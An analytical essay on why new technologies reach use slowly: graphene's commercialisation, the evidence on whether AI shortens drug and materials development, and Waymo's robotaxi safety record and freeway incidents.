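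Estimates of the total graphene market are unreliable. McKenzie cites a research roadmap that valued the market at about $100 million in 2022, growing at 20 to 30 per cent a year. At that rate, it would reach $210 million to $290 million in 2026. The same roadmap predicts that graphene applications could be worth $5.5 billion by 2027, which would require growth of about 120 per cent a year from the 2022 figure. The larger number may include the full value of products that contain only a little graphene.

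A second-hand estimate from Codex International (2023) put world graphene production at about 3,800 tonnes a year. *Opportunities for nanomaterials in more sustainable aviation* lists five companies whose combined capacity was 7,000 tonnes, including 4,000 at the Canadian company NanoXplore. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that graphene powder factories have had more capacity than orders.

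### Promises and the Flagship's accounts

After the Nobel Prize, people proposed graphene for faster transistors, bendable phones, lighter aircraft and even a space elevator. In 2013 the European Union launched the Graphene Flagship, a ten-year research project with a budget of €1 billion. Chemistry World's *A decade on how has the EU’s €1 billion gamble* describes the project's aim as bringing graphene to market in faster electronic and optical devices, longer-lasting batteries and greener construction materials.

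Better manufacturing could not make ordinary graphene suitable for processors, because it has no *band gap*, the range of energies that electrons in a semiconductor cannot have. Without one, a graphene transistor never switches fully off, and a processor with billions of them would waste a great deal of power. Researchers can open a gap by cutting graphene into narrow ribbons or changing it chemically, but this usually makes it conduct less well. Graphene sensors reached the market first partly because they do not need to switch off.

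In other uses, graphene had to compete with improving or established technology. McKenzie attended a workshop in 2011 on using graphene to carry heat away from LED bulbs. By 2020 a bulb needed only five watts and gave off barely two as heat, so heat was no longer much of a problem for makers. Graphene could also replace indium tin oxide, the transparent conductor in touchscreens, but screen makers already had factories for the oxide, which worked well enough.

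When the Flagship's first ten years ended, its director, Jari Kinaret, reported 83 patents, 17 spin-off companies and just over 100 products, according to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023). The spin-offs had raised about €130 million from private investors. SwissCore's *10 years of collaborative research in Graphene* puts the figures at 20 spin-offs and €170 million, based on the European Commission's assessment.

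The Graphene Flagship also cites an estimate by WifOR, a German economics institute, that the project's economic impact was 14.5 times the Commission's direct investment. Innovations Report's *Graphene research* gives WifOR's total as €5.9 billion, which implies a direct investment of about €400 million. Chemistry World compares the same €5.9 billion with €1.4 billion invested in European graphene projects, a ratio of about four. Chalmers, the Swedish university that coordinated the project, quotes a contribution to GDP of €3.8 billion in EU countries between 2014 and 2030, so part of the benefit is a forecast.

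These figures don't measure graphene sales. A list of 100 products counts a sensor that sold ten units the same as one that sold a million. The Flagship produced much research and many companies, but its accounts give little evidence that customers had begun to depend on graphene.

### Chemical registration and toxicity tests

In the EU, companies must register a chemical if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. They must provide more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and the standard requirements include a 28-day animal study at 10 tonnes and a 90-day study at 100. Since 2020, they have also had to provide separate data on nanoscale forms. In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical commercially, and the agency's review often takes longer than that. Companies that make no more than 10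 tonnes a year can apply for an exemption with a 30-day review.

These rules can delay a powder maker that wants to expand. A small producer may put off expensive tests until it has large orders, while a car maker may hesitate to place large orders with a supplier that cannot legally fill them. But registration cannot explain why graphene electronics took so long. A tonne of single-layer film would cover 1,300 square kilometres, so a film maker is unlikely ever to reach the EU threshold.

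Poor quality also means that a clean safety test of one supplier's graphene powder is weak evidence that another's is safe. *Synthesis and Functionalization of Graphene Materials for Biomedical Applications* describes tests of 36 commercial graphene materials on cells. Nearly all contained contaminants, which were the main cause of their toxicity. The Flagship's research found no major health concern, according to McKenzie, but it could not test every product. Implants need much more evidence, so approval will probably delay the graphene brain implants that Flagship researchers are developing.

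### A normal pace, or no use that needs it

Graphene's supporters can argue that 22 years is not unusual for a new material, since published estimates commonly run from 10 to 20 years and it took 50 years for an airliner to have carbon-fibre wings. They can also argue that companies could not have designed reliable products much earlier, because buyers had no agreed test until 2021 and Paragraf opened its foundry only in 2025. McKenzie thinks graphene is finally delivering on its promise, but he does not expect graphene batteries for electric vehicles before the 2030s.

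On a pessimistic view, graphene slightly improves many products but makes possible no new product that people badly want. A tyre maker, for example, can use it this year and drop it next year if the price rises. *Graphene enterprise* found in 2016 that most graphene companies produced small volumes of the material and few had moved on to making devices, which requires different skills. Many of these companies were looking for a use for something they already knew how to make, and improving its quality might not give them one, even over another twenty years.

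Repeat orders, especially from customers who pay full price without a research grant, would help show whether slow manufacturing or weak demand has delayed graphene's commercial use. So would a product that becomes noticeably worse when its maker replaces graphene with another material, as might be true of sensors for very cold equipment. If sales keep growing at 20 to 30 per cent a year from the 2022 estimate, they will pass $1 billion between about 2031 and 2035. If they level off well before then, while reliable graphene is cheap and easy to buy, weak demand will explain the delay better than slow manufacturing.

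## Whether AI speeds up drugs and materials that must still be tested

Drug companies say AI has shortened their search for new molecules, in some cases by half. Patients gain only if drugs reach them sooner or fail less often. The first drugs developed with substantial help from AI have now been in human trials long enough to provide some evidence on both points.

### Success rates in human trials

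*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic count of trial results for drugs from biotech companies built around AI. By the end of 2023, 24 of these drugs had completed Phase I and 21 (88 per cent) had succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 per cent. Ten had completed Phase II and four (40 per cent) had succeeded, compared with an industry rate of about 29 per cent. The Phase II difference could be due to chance, because if each of ten ordinary drugs had a 29 per cent chance of success, four or more would succeed about a third of the time.

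Later figures add less evidence than they seem to. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports almost identical rates from PitchBook, a financial data company, and also mentions only ten completed trials. PitchBook probably looked at many of the same drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer Phase II success rate of 45 per cent, again from limited data.

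IQVIA's 2026 comparison is more careful because it sets small companies that use AI against other small companies instead of the whole industry. Roland reports that 75 per cent of the AI programmes passed Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than for the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. His team counted only programmes whose use of AI they could verify, which left a sample he calls "relatively small".

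The Phase I result could partly reflect which projects the companies chose. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. Such a project is safer than average if people have tolerated earlier drugs that act on the same target. The companies' incentives could also have affected the result, because a drug "passes" Phase I when its maker decides to continue, and a company whose investors are paying for its AI platform may be reluctant to stop.

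The pattern still makes sense, because Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule that software can learn from large laboratory datasets, such as how much of it people tolerate and how the body handles it. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Chemists largely solved poor absorption during the 1990s without raising the overall success rate, and AI may be making a similar improvement.

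If every company reached a 75 per cent success rate in Phase I and nothing else changed, the likelihood of approval in Chancellor's data would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent. That would be a large gain in efficiency, but no successful drug would arrive sooner.

### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and REC-994

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that the company used one program to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate and refine the molecule. Insilico began the project in 2019, chose its candidate about 18 months later, and first tested it in people in late 2021.

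The Phase IIa trial gave 71 Chinese patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. It measured lung capacity as the amount of air a patient could force out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily amount as a single dose, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

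Each group had only about 18 patients. The June 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres therefore has a standard error of about 66, and a drug with no effect would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, roughly 7 per cent of the time. Picking the best of three schedules also makes the drug look better than it is. A column in MedCity News calls the result encouraging but says researchers did not design the trial to prove efficacy.

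Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the Phase III trial had received the drug. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. If half of them receive the placebo, the trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations. For a comparison of two groups in the Phase IIa trial, the effect would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to give the same chance.

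The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions", so in 2029 or 2030. That would be about eight or nine years after the first human test, no faster than the median of eight years that Smith and colleagues found for recent drugs. AI saved time earlier, when Insilico was choosing a candidate. BioSpace reports that this step has typically taken Insilico 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years elsewhere, a saving of one to three years.

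Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is much closer to approval. A mid-stage trial began in August 2021. According to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*, the Japanese company Takeda bought the drug from Nimbus Therapeutics in 2022 for $4 billion upfront. Takeda reports that in two Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, about 70 per cent of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on the placebo and 30 to 32 per cent on apremilast, an older pill. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

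This is strong evidence that the drug works but weaker evidence about AI. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme in the immune system that Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu already blocked, so Nimbus did not have to find a new target. The newer molecule seems better. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that it completely cleared the skin of over 35 per cent of patients, more than two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu. But AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and that people dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug.

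The American company Recursion had a clearer failure with REC-994. Its software compares microscope images of healthy and diseased cells to find compounds that make the diseased ones look normal. It identified an existing compound as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which leaky clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. In September 2024 Recursion reported a one-year trial in 62 patients. The drug was safe, and scans suggested that the clusters had shrunk in patients on the higher dose, but the patients were not clearly better. In May 2025 the company dropped the drug because longer follow-up had not confirmed the trend on the scans.

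An earlier case shows that a drug designed quickly can still fail in trials. MedCity News reports that the British company Exscientia designed DSP-1181 for the drug maker Sumitomo in about 12 months instead of the usual five years. Sumitomo abandoned it after Phase I because it did not meet the expected criteria. The software had learnt to predict how a molecule would bind to its target, but not whether the target was the right one for the disease.

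### The first approvals

The FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that China's regulator has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a drug that AI helped to select. It comes from Westlake University and treats mild to moderate Covid-19. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and relies largely on the university's account.

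Westlake's chemists started with a library of 49 billion compounds, each tagged with an identifying strand of DNA. Laboratory screening reduced these to just over 100, and an AI model then took a few days to narrow them to nine, six of which proved highly active. AI therefore saved the team from testing about 90 molecules by hand. The team also used AI during the two years it spent improving the chosen molecule.

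The university says the drug took three and a half years from discovery of the candidate to the end of its trials. Pharmvestnik's *Китай одобрил первый в мире ИИ-препарат от COVID-19* compares this with the usual 10 to 15 years, but that range normally includes the search for a candidate and the regulator's review. Mprosevir acts on the same viral enzyme as Paxlovid, so its target was well proven. Pfizer first made Paxlovid's main ingredient in July 2020, starting from work on an earlier coronavirus, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use in December 2021. The short illness, the large number of patients and the known target explain Mprosevir's speed at least as well as AI does.

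### Predicted crystals and robot laboratories

AI has produced far more candidates in materials science. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. A neural network estimates the energies of proposed crystals, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones, and the network then learns from the results. The researchers count a crystal as stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition would have lower energy. About 381,000 of the predictions passed this test when the competing compounds included the other predictions, and other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

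Stability in this sense does not guarantee that a compound can be made or would be useful. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds were small variations on known ones or contained rare radioactive elements, such as promethium, that are impractical for products.

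The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was designed to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. Its robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace and measure the product with X-rays. Software then interprets the X-ray pattern and, if the recipe failed, chooses another. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

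In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element sits in its own place in the crystal, but two elements often share the same places at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder, and the automated analysis was too crude to tell the difference. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

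Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties, drew a similar objection. Its developers asked for a crystal with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. The sample they made measured 169, which is fairly close. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the sample appeared to be a disordered compound that other researchers had reported in 1972.

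Automated laboratories have done better when they measured a useful property directly. In *Delocalized, asynchronous, closed-loop discovery of organic laser emitters* (2024), Strieth-Kalthoff, Hao and colleagues linked five laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. The laboratories made light-emitting molecules from standard building blocks and tested them, and software chose which to make next. Twenty-one of the molecules were among the best organic laser materials known.

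There is hardly any reliable evidence on whether AI methods bring products to market sooner. A widely reported economics paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), claimed that an AI tool had helped a company's scientists discover 44 per cent more materials and build 17 per cent more product prototypes. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

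Synthesis alone would be a bottleneck even if every GNoME prediction were sound. At 41 compounds in 17 days, one A-Lab would need more than 400 years to make all 381,000. The compounds would still need qualification, which none of these projects had reached when it published. A faster search also cannot shorten durability tests. For example, testing whether a battery material survives 1,000 charge-discharge cycles of four hours each takes about 167 days.

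### How much faster discovery can shorten the total

Suppose a drug takes 13 years, with five before the first human trial and eight from then to approval. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, that stage takes half a year and the total falls to 8.5 years, so the whole process is only about 1.5 times as fast.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. If a fraction f of the time goes into a stage that becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

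1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is 5/13 and s is 10, which gives a factor of 1.53. As s grows without limit, the factor approaches 13/8, or 1.63. The table shows the effect of speeding up other stages too. It uses the 17 months of idle time between trials that Roland reported and the 5.7 years within which a quarter of the cancer drugs in Smith and colleagues' study won approval.

| Assumption | Years before human trials | Years from first trial to approval | Total | Times faster |
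|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 8 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 2.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| Discovery is ten times faster | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Discovery is instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Ten times faster, with no idle time between trials | 0.5 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Ten times faster, with trials and review in 5.7 years | 0.5 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 2.1 |

Current reports from drug companies fit the second row at best. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) quotes senior scientists who say that AI has cut by as much as half the time needed to produce new molecules and get them into trials. Chemists at Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, at eight weeks each, and now need three rounds of four weeks. This work is now more than five times faster, taking 12 weeks instead of about 64, but that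 saves only one year out of 13.

If the Phase II success rate doubled, companies would need to start half as many drugs in Phase I for each approval, but each successful drug would still spend eight years in trials and review. The benefit is greatest for a team that tests candidates one after another. With the rates and durations used earlier for Chancellor's data, the doubling would cut such a team's average wait for an approval from 47 years to 27.

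More candidate molecules would not necessarily lead to more drugs. Public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market, according to a column in Timmerman Report. Without the better early tests that Scannell and Bosley urged, software that adds another million such molecules may lead to few new drugs.

The number of AI drugs in trials has so far grown slowly. Ya Libnan reports that researchers counted 129 candidates at 69 companies in March 2026, up from about 117 candidates eight months earlier, and that most were in early stages. Investment and licensing deals grew much faster, reaching $46 billion in the first half of 2026 after $43 billion in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped count the candidates, expects the number to rise sharply within three years.

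### Amodei's argument and the replies

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted a far larger effect in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100. He defined powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can direct experiments as well as analyse data.

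Amodei argued that much progress in biology depends on a few broad techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, and that more researchers, or cleverer ones, could have invented many of them sooner. He did not claim that AI could do without experiments, but he argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly, so drugs with larger effects would need less testing. He cited the Covid-19 vaccines as an example of how quickly regulators can act when something works well.

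Amodei's prediction is compatible with the 1.5-fold limit, because the limit applies to the time needed for one drug, while he is predicting how many advances will arrive in a decade. A thousand teams working in parallel can produce many drugs after the same delay. The prediction is harder to meet when each advance depends on the one before. About four to eight successive generations of drugs fit into 50 to 100 years at 13 years each, but only one fits into a decade at 8.5 years each.

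However, researchers can learn from a trial long before a regulator approves anything. If a small human study takes 18 months, they can run six in a row within a decade. So the prediction depends heavily on how much they can learn from short studies, cells and simulations, and how often they have to wait for a large trial to find out that they were wrong.

In Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo argues that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from laboratory experiments and animals, which represent human biology imperfectly. Without much more data from people, she does not expect AI to predict trial results with near certainty. She proposes running more early "learning trials", and running them faster. The evidence so far supports her. The AI programmes in IQVIA's data did no better than others in Phase II, and REC-994 had looked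 promising in cells. But a drug now finishing Phase II probably left the laboratory around 2021 or 2022, so those programmes mostly used older software, and their results reveal little about what current models can do.

Teslo's other objection is that even with a perfect model, researchers would still have to show that every drug improves some outcome, and in chronic diseases the outcomes that matter most take years to appear. A passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's post of the same title (2026) gives ageing as the extreme case, because researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades.

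Under the formula for trials that count events, the time needed depends heavily on the size of the drug's effect. Suppose 20,000 older people join a trial of a drug against ageing and 1.5 per cent of them would die each year without it. If the drug cuts the death rate by 10 per cent, researchers need about 2,830 deaths for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, which would take more than nine years. If it halves the death rate from the first day, they need only about 65 deaths, which would take less than four months. Amodei is therefore right that a drug with a dramatic effect can be proved quickly, as long as it also acts quickly, but a drug that slows ageing might have no visible effect for years.

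Better drugs might not make trials much smaller either, because companies also have to look for harms. Zasocitinib's effect on the skin was so large that about ten patients in each group would have been enough to distinguish it from a placebo, and about 30 from apremilast, but Takeda tested it in nearly 3,000. International guidelines for drugs that people take for years call for about 1,500 people to receive the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. Even if none of those 1,500 people had a particular harm, it could still affect up to about 1 in 500 patients, by the rule of three.

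Regulators accept more uncertainty about drugs for deadly diseases with no good treatment, and the argument for shorter trials is much stronger for those drugs. The leukaemia drug imatinib went from its first human trial in June 1998 to FDA approval in May 2001. Its makers developed it without modern AI, but AI could make such fast approvals more common if it finds more targets that a disease depends on as heavily as that leukaemia depends on imatinib's target.

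*AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, responds to a more specific claim, Anthropic's announcement of tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If the whole process became ten times faster, a wait of 10 to 15 years would shrink to little more than a year. In the 13-year example, if discovery took half a year, less than ten months would remain for all human trials and the review. The main trial of lecanemab followed each patient for nearly twice that long.

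Amodei now makes a more modest claim. Ya Libnan reports that at Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, he said that trials would still take time but that AI could speed them up substantially. Aliza Apple, who runs an AI programme at Eli Lilly, thinks that people who talk of curing all disease overstate what AI can do. She said it would be great for them to cure one disease before discussing the rest.

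### AI in recruitment and trial operations

Companies can also use AI in the trials themselves, which take up most of the remaining time. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio, a start-up that uses AI to speed up trials because it regards them as the real bottleneck. *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (Axios, 2026) reports an analysis by the Tufts team, which found that AI agents could save months in cancer trials by recruiting patients, monitoring results and interpreting data.

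Recruitment is a good place to save time, since enrolment took an average of 16.3 months in 2025. If software that searches medical records halved this in both Phase II and Phase III, a drug would reach patients about 16 months sooner. That is more time than Novo Nordisk saved in chemistry. The saving would be smaller in a trial that can end only after enough events have occurred, and there might be none for a rare disease if hospitals already know all the patients.

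Statisticians can also use AI to reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on past trials predicts how each patient would fare without the drug, and the analysis then removes the variation that the model explains. If the predictions have a correlation r with the real outcomes, the trial needs 1 − r² times the original number of patients. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial of 1,050 patients described earlier would need about 788, and at 35 patients a month enrolment would take 22 or 23 months instead of 30. The European Medicines Agency accepted one version of this method in 2022. A poor model reduces the number of patients needed by little or nothing, but it does not bias the result, because patients still receive the drug or a placebo at random.

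According to Ya Libnan, Sanofi used AI to choose a dose of its asthma drug lunsekimig from early biological data, and saved at least a year by skipping the trial that would normally compare doses. This is the clearest reported case of AI shortening the human testing of a drug. But the account is the company's own, and a poor choice of dose might become apparent only in the later, larger trials.

None of this is visible yet in the industry's averages. The IQVIA Institute found that trials took longer in 2025 than the year before and that the gaps between them grew by three months. Part of the slowdown came from a change in the mix of trials. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, but they also made up more of the total, which cancelled out the gain. The Owl Posting essay *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues that AI will do little for drugs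 already in trials, though its author says he argues this with slightly more conviction than he feels. Companies chose the molecule, the target and often the dose for those drugs years ago. A trial that finished in 2025 had probably enrolled its first patients by 2023, before most companies had AI agents to help run it.

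## Self-driving cars from the DARPA races to paid robotaxis

Self-driving cars have the longest record of any AI system that must be shown to work in the physical world. They first finished a long race in 2005, and a taxi service first carried the public regularly with nobody at the wheel in 2020, 15 years later. It took over five more years for one company to reach 500,000 rides a week.

### From desert races to a taxi service

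In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry drove a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. DARPA held its 2007 race on the streets of a disused air force base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six cars finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's entry won.

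Google hired engineers from both winning teams and began its own project in 2009. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND research institute, reports that by 2015 Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles, with trained staff ready to take over, and had been in 11 crashes. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. Two years later Waymo began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, but most of its cars still had an employee behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

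Growth was slow at first, and Waymo did not report its first million miles with no human driver until 2023 (Waymo, 2023). It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*), 250,000 by April 2025 and 500,000 by March 2026 (Levin, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). On 1 September 2026 Waymo reached 14 cities, though it serves only part of each (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*, 2026).

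Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026 and has almost certainly missed that target. In November it still described its service as "over half a million trips each week", according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Even if rides had kept doubling every eleven months, they would have reached only about 880,000 a week by December. In California, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in September, just 8 per cent above the April peak, according to Hubbard's analysis of the state regulator's figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

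### How many miles would prove a car safe

Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. The answer, by the rule of three, is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a death rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles.

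Such a result would show only that the cars were no worse than people. To show that they are better, a company has to drive

n = λ((z_α + z_β)/(λ₀ − λ))²

miles, where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ is the car's. For 95 per cent confidence in a one-sided test and 80 per cent power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than people, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need more than 500 years. If the cars are only 5 per cent safer, n rises to 215 billion. The gap between the two rates is squared, just as halving a drug's effect quadruples the number of patients in its trial.

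A dramatic improvement is much easier to prove. If driverless cars prevented 80 per cent of deaths, a company that drove about 580 million miles would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing no more than two deaths, few enough to show that its cars were safer. (This comes from the Poisson distribution, since the formula above is unreliable when it predicts so few deaths.)

The time also depends on the size of the fleet. In June 2026, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate at which 275 million miles takes about 16 months. But to build a fleet that large, it had to put cars on the road before anyone had this evidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release, and recommended pilot studies, simulation and rules that regulators revise as they learn.

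Miles driven by an old software version are weaker evidence about its replacement. Suppose a version drives for four weeks, or 16 million miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it would cause 0.17 deaths on average. A version twice as deadly as human drivers would still have a 70 per cent chance of causing none. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and relies on internal checks to judge whether each new one is safe before release.

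### What Waymo's crash data show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rates are known exactly.

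| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Rates per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 against 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 against 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 against 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently at 56.7 million miles. At 7.1 million miles they found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), so the result has hardly changed while the distance has grown almost fortyfold. Insurance claims show a similar reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92 per cent fewer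 injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for people in recent cars with modern safety features.

Waymo produces most of these comparisons itself, though from public crash reports that it must file with the federal government. Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo also makes a debatable adjustment, raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones, so the cars might look less impressive beside a sober, attentive driver.

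Empty cars could also bias the comparison, since they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard reports that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California from July to September had no rider. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off fell by as much as injury crashes did. A larger limitation is that the comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare.

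Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. It probably passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in early July 2026, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and a different car then struck and killed him. If these were the only fatal crashes involving a Waymo, the rate was about 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than twice the human rate.

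With two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to show that its death rate is below the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At its present pace, and with no more deaths, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Even then, the national rate would be a rough standard, because it includes deaths on freeways and country roads. For now, serious injuries are the surrogate endpoint. The 95 per cent reduction in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too, provided that the same kinds of crash cause both.

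### Rare situations and the limits of simulation

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. The company stopped freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles for a software update, and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

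Other failures had involved uncommon events. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists cars that passed stopped school buses, entered flooded streets and shut down during a power cut. Engineers need a long time to find such problems because each is rare. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million test miles by 2015, and would have met a situation that arises once in a million miles only once or twice. Waymo's present fleet would meet it about four times a week. When the software cannot resolve a situation, the car can send a request for help to remote staff, and Hubbard counts about four such requests for every 100 rides in California.

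Simulation lets engineers create rare situations on purpose. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2019, roughly the distance that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to prove a 20 per cent improvement. But simulated miles are not equivalent to road miles. Programmers decide what happens in them and how other drivers react, so a hazard that nobody included in the model will never appear.

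Researchers can base simulations on real crashes instead. Waymo's staff reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes such as speeding, but it does not cover mistakes that only software would make.

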